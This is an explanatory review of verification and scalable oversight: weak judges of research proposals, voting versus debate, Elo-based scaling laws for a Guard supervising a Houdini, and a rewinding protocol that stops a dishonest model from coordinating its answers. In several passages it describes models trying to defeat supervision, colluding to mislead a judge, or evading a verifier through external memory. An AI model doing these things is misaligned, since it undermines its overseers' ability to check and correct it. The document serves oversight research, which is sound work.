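The two kinds of training used the same number of updates but not the same compute. For each update in training on checks, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems. The researchers then selected 128 solutions, and the model judged each one eight times. That makes 2,048 outputs per update, compared with 1,024 for training on solutions. The shorter outputs may have offset the difference, but Chen and colleagues compare the methods by updates, not by total tokens. Their results support including verification in training, especially if the model will later check its own work, but they don't establish that this uses less training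 compute.

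## What if the checker is weaker than the model it checks?

Nearly every result so far comes from a task with an answer key or a set of tests. Researchers choose such tasks because a program can score thousands of outputs, which makes it easy to compare ways of dividing the budget. Developers also use the key to measure a verifier's false acceptance rate, run a labelled pilot or reward correct verdicts in training. When a task has no key, as with a research plan or a legal analysis, the developer can still generate more candidates and run more checks, but can't see directly whether they improve the result.

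Automated research shows how much a benchmark score helps. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures that benchmarks can measure, such as deception, and the agents' best methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Without a benchmark, a person or a model has to judge the work, and that judge may be less capable than the model that produced it.

### What a verifier adds to a generator

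Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a measure of how much a verifier can contribute. Suppose a verifier scores a model's outputs, and the pipeline then gives more weight to those with high scores. If U is the average quality of the outputs before weighting and U_v the average after it, the generation–verification gap is

gap = U_v − U.

The verifier can be the same model or a different one. The gap can be positive only if the outputs vary and the verifier's scores carry information about their quality. If a model always writes its most likely answer, the verifier has nothing to choose from. Song and colleagues expect a positive gap in domains where checking an answer is easier than finding one.

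*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) measures the gap by treating majority voting as the verifier and comparing the vote's accuracy with that of a single answer. The vote was more accurate on three test datasets. But voting works whenever the correct answer is the most common one, even if the model can't recognise a correct solution, so a developer can learn little from this result about checking proofs or research plans.

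Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, how far selected accuracy falls below coverage. On GPQA Diamond, their Weaver system has a gap of 29.2 percentage points by Song and colleagues' definition and 8.9 by this one. A better verifier widens the first gap and narrows the second. *The Future of Facts* (2026) studies the gap for factual knowledge. Checking facts may be no easier than recalling them, since a model that doesn't know a date has little basis for judging one.

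A weak checker can still improve a strong generator's accuracy if it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time, and a weak checker accepts 80% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The precision ceiling, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.06), or 92%, two points above a single attempt. But measuring those acceptance rates requires knowing which answers are correct.

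### Research judgment without an answer key

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Researchers from outside that discussion preferred the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

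Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models tested as judges, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Most of these judges were newer than the model that wrote the proposals, so a stronger generator doesn't explain their poor results. Fable 5 was the only model that consistently improved with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

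Even 60% could be partly luck. If all 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best of them would reach about 60% between a third and a half of the time. Fable 5's improvement with effort is only weak evidence against luck, because every run used the same pairs.

The labels are uncertain too. If all researchers have the same accuracy h and make independent errors, two of them agree with probability h² + (1 − h)², which is 0.77 at h = 0.87. A perfect judge would then match only 87% of the labels, and a judge that matched 60% of them would be right on about 64% of pairs. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model wrote few tokens and could not search the web.

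### How many judgments would be enough?

Suppose a judge is right on 60% of pairs and its errors are independent across judgments. A majority vote then needs 13 judgments to reach 77% accuracy, 41 to reach 90% and 67 to reach 95%. The number needed grows roughly as 1/(a − 0.5)², where a is the accuracy of one judgment, so a judge that is right 55% of the time needs about four times as many.

Price would not be the main obstacle. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, 67 comparisons cost about $13 if each takes 5,000 output tokens. With people who are right 77% of the time, it takes nine independent judgments for the majority to be right more than 95% of the time. If they spend ten minutes on each of the two proposals and are paid $60 an hour, the nine judgments cost $180.

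The calculation fails if the judgments tend to be wrong on the same pairs, as repeated judgments from one model usually do. If a judge is always right on the same 60% of pairs and always wrong on the rest, the majority of a thousand votes is still right on only 60%. In general, as votes are added, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of pairs on which the judge is right more than half the time.

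Baig and colleagues found some of these shared errors. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points, though averaging over both orders cancels most of that. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on it. When both proposals answered the same question, this drove 42% of the models' predictions, compared with 5% for other pairs. When they removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on 18 such pairs rose by 17 points. Removing it took no extra compute, whereas collecting more votes with the question still in the prompt would have repeated the mistake.

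The distinction between random and shared errors also applies in training. If a judge's errors are random and it classifies 60% of correct answers and 60% of wrong answers correctly, then J = 0.2, and by the J² rule a developer needs about 25 times as many answers as with a perfect judge. When errors are shared, the model instead learns to write whatever the judge overrates.

### Evidence from tools and experiments

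A judge can do better if the extra compute gives it new information. The disagreements between the *TASTE* researchers suggest what kind of information would help. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A second reading or a literature search could resolve many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment might settle. But 21% came from differences in how the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility, which no tool can settle for them.

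Models do much better when they can run experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems, with up to 40 hours on an H100 graphics processor for each run. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The baseline for each problem was the best attempt by a human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less experimental compute than that baseline to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

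*TASTE* and *TasteVal* measure different skills. In *TasteVal* the problem is already chosen, while the *TASTE* researchers also had to judge whether a problem was worth solving. A *TasteVal* model also receives the result of each experiment before designing the next, so it can correct a bad guess, but a judge of written proposals gets no such feedback.

### Debate against voting

Debate is another way to add information. In the version researchers have tested most, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. A fair test compares this with a vote over independent answers generated with the same compute.

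Voting explains most of the benefit of debate in *Debate or Vote* (2025). Across seven benchmarks, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 72.1% to 76.9% without any communication between the models. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares a three-round debate among three small models with a vote among nine independent answers. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but was indistinguishable from the vote on both. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate processed 3.4 times as many in total because each model rereads the others' answers in every round. With the same total, the vote could have used about 30 answers.

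In the same experiments, debate did correct some errors, although voting did at least as well on the same budget. Changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong, mostly in the first exchange. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models.

A pipeline could save compute by running a debate only when it is likely to help, but such cases are hard to identify. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tested a rule that uses only three initial votes. The rule could find cases where debate was safe, but not those where it was useful. On average, debate was only slightly better than voting, because many of its wins and losses cancelled out.

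*MADIAVE* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for debate on a task where models infer product attributes that a listing doesn't state. With ten calls to GPT-4o each, debate reached 87.9% accuracy and a majority vote 86.7%, compared with 85.7% for a single answer. The gain over voting was larger for home products, at 2.6 points. Later calls in a debate also include the earlier answers as input, so debate probably used more tokens than voting for the same number of calls.

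### When the judge is weaker than the debaters

In debate, two capable models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. As with critiques for human judges, the hope is that each debater will point out flaws the judge would have missed.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled how success depends on the difference in ability. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the supervision. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess, and the Guard wins with probability

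1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G and E_H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini in that game. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a 400-point deficit gives it 9%. A model's rating in the game depends on its general ability, which Engels and colleagues took from the Chatbot Arena rankings. The game rating stays flat while a model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line over a middle range, and levels off when further ability no longer helps.

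In the debate game, the debaters (the Houdinis) argued for three rounds, and the judge (the Guard) read the transcript without access to the source material. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, while the debaters' ratings stayed about the same regardless of their general ability. Two other question sets gave similar results, but on a fourth, neither side's rating changed much with general ability. On the first three sets, a developer would therefore gain more from a stronger judge than from stronger debaters.

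Oversight can also proceed in levels, with a trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. Each step is easier than a single large one, but every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' success probabilities to get the overall probability of success.

Suppose game ratings rise one for one with general ability, and a Guard's game rating is 400 points above that of an equally able Houdini. If the final model is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, a Guard with only one level is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With two levels, each step is an even match, and both steps succeed 25% of the time. Four levels give about 33%, but ten give only 23% because there are more chances to fail. If Guards have no advantage at equal ability, one level is best, although it succeeds only 1% of the time.

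Applied to their debate results, the model predicts 51.7% success when the final model is 400 points above the first Guard, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking at random. It predicts 9.4% to 13.5% for the other three games, but random play almost never wins those games, so debate's higher figure doesn't make it the better method.

The model includes the number of levels but not the compute they use. Going from one level to four means supervising three intermediate models as well as the final one, and a developer would have to compare the gain with what the same compute would achieve if used on a stronger first judge. The experiments also relied on prompts to make models deceptive and on the assumption that debaters would oppose each other, but two advanced models might cooperate to mislead the judge.

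### Checking a few steps out of millions

Decomposition splits a large judgment into smaller questions for a weak checker. A legal expert can't read hundreds of pages of company records for every training label, but could answer a narrow question about one page. But a large judgment may contain millions of small ones. Debate can reduce how many the judge has to check if the debaters narrow their dispute to a few steps. This requires at least one honest debater, and even then a dishonest one may build an argument whose flaw the honest one can't find.

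Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, remove the need for an honest debater on some tasks. Their protocol lets a verifier check the result of a long computation that repeatedly consults an oracle, which could be a person or a database. It works as follows:

1. The model under supervision prepares a record of every answer it claims the oracle would give, and of how those answers lead to the result.
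2. The verifier saves the model's state.
3. It asks for a small piece of the record, restores the saved state, and asks for another piece.
4. It uses these pieces to test whether the record is consistent, and puts a random sample of the small questions to the real oracle.

Restoring the state before each question prevents a dishonest model from adapting its answers to the questions it has already received. The model has no memory of those questions, so its answers are equivalent to a record fixed in advance.

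The random sample is enough only if the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A wrong result then requires more than that fraction of wrong answers, and k random questions catch at least one of them with probability of at least

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

At ε = 1%, about 300 questions give a 95% chance, however long the computation is. At ten minutes per question, a person would need 50 hours to answer them, compared with more than 19 years of nonstop work for a million.

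In a test on computations with up to 67 million oracle questions, the verifier used a median of about 76, with a target error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion). At the largest size, it took an eighth as long as direct evaluation, but it saved time only above about seven million questions. By the formula, 76 questions meet the error target only if ε is about 30%, so these computations must have been very robust. At ε = 1%, the same target requires about 2,800 questions.

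This approach reduces the verifier's work and the number of questions to the oracle, which matters most when the oracle is a person. The supervised model must still do the whole computation and prepare the record, and the verifier must read the full description of the computation once in advance. The model must also have no memory outside the saved state, since even a note in an external file would let it coordinate its answers.

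Robustness is the hardest condition to meet. If one page in a thousand proves that a company broke the law, a single wrong answer changes the verdict, and a small sample will probably miss that page. A hidden backdoor in a program poses the same problem. The protocol also treats the oracle's answers as correct, so it can't fix a mistake that human reviewers share. The oracle in the test was a small classifier that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. Applying the method to language models would require someone to write the judgment as a precise computation.

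### Where to use human reviewers

Human judgments are a limited resource even when a protocol needs few of them. Baig and colleagues used about 90 hours of researchers' time to score and discuss their proposals, or roughly an hour for each pair in the final benchmark.

Keeping only some of the judgments produced much better labels. The table shows how often researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with a preference between two proposals for the same question.

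| Judgments kept | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence only | 59% | 68% |

Discussion alone did not help, and confidence alone helped only a little. Combining the two raised agreement to 68%, but only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion qualified. Requiring a score difference of at least two points raised agreement to 83% but left fewer than 20 comparisons. Agreement was measured against people outside the discussion, so the increase can't come simply from two researchers persuading each other.

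A developer who uses such labels for training can leave out the unclear cases, but one whose pipeline has to decide every case must choose which ones to send to people. Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs with 60% accuracy, and people can review 100 of them with 77% accuracy. Reviewing 100 random pairs raises overall accuracy to 61.7%, while reviewing 100 on which the model is no better than chance raises it to 62.7%.

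The same 100 reviews can achieve more if they reveal an error that affects many pairs. In the *TASTE* experiment, about a fifth of the benchmark's pairs shared an original question, and removing it raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. A similar fix would add about 3.4 points across all 1,000 pairs and also improve later judgments. To find such errors, reviewers need to see some randomly chosen pairs as well as those the model is unsure about, because a model can be confident in a mistake it makes every time.
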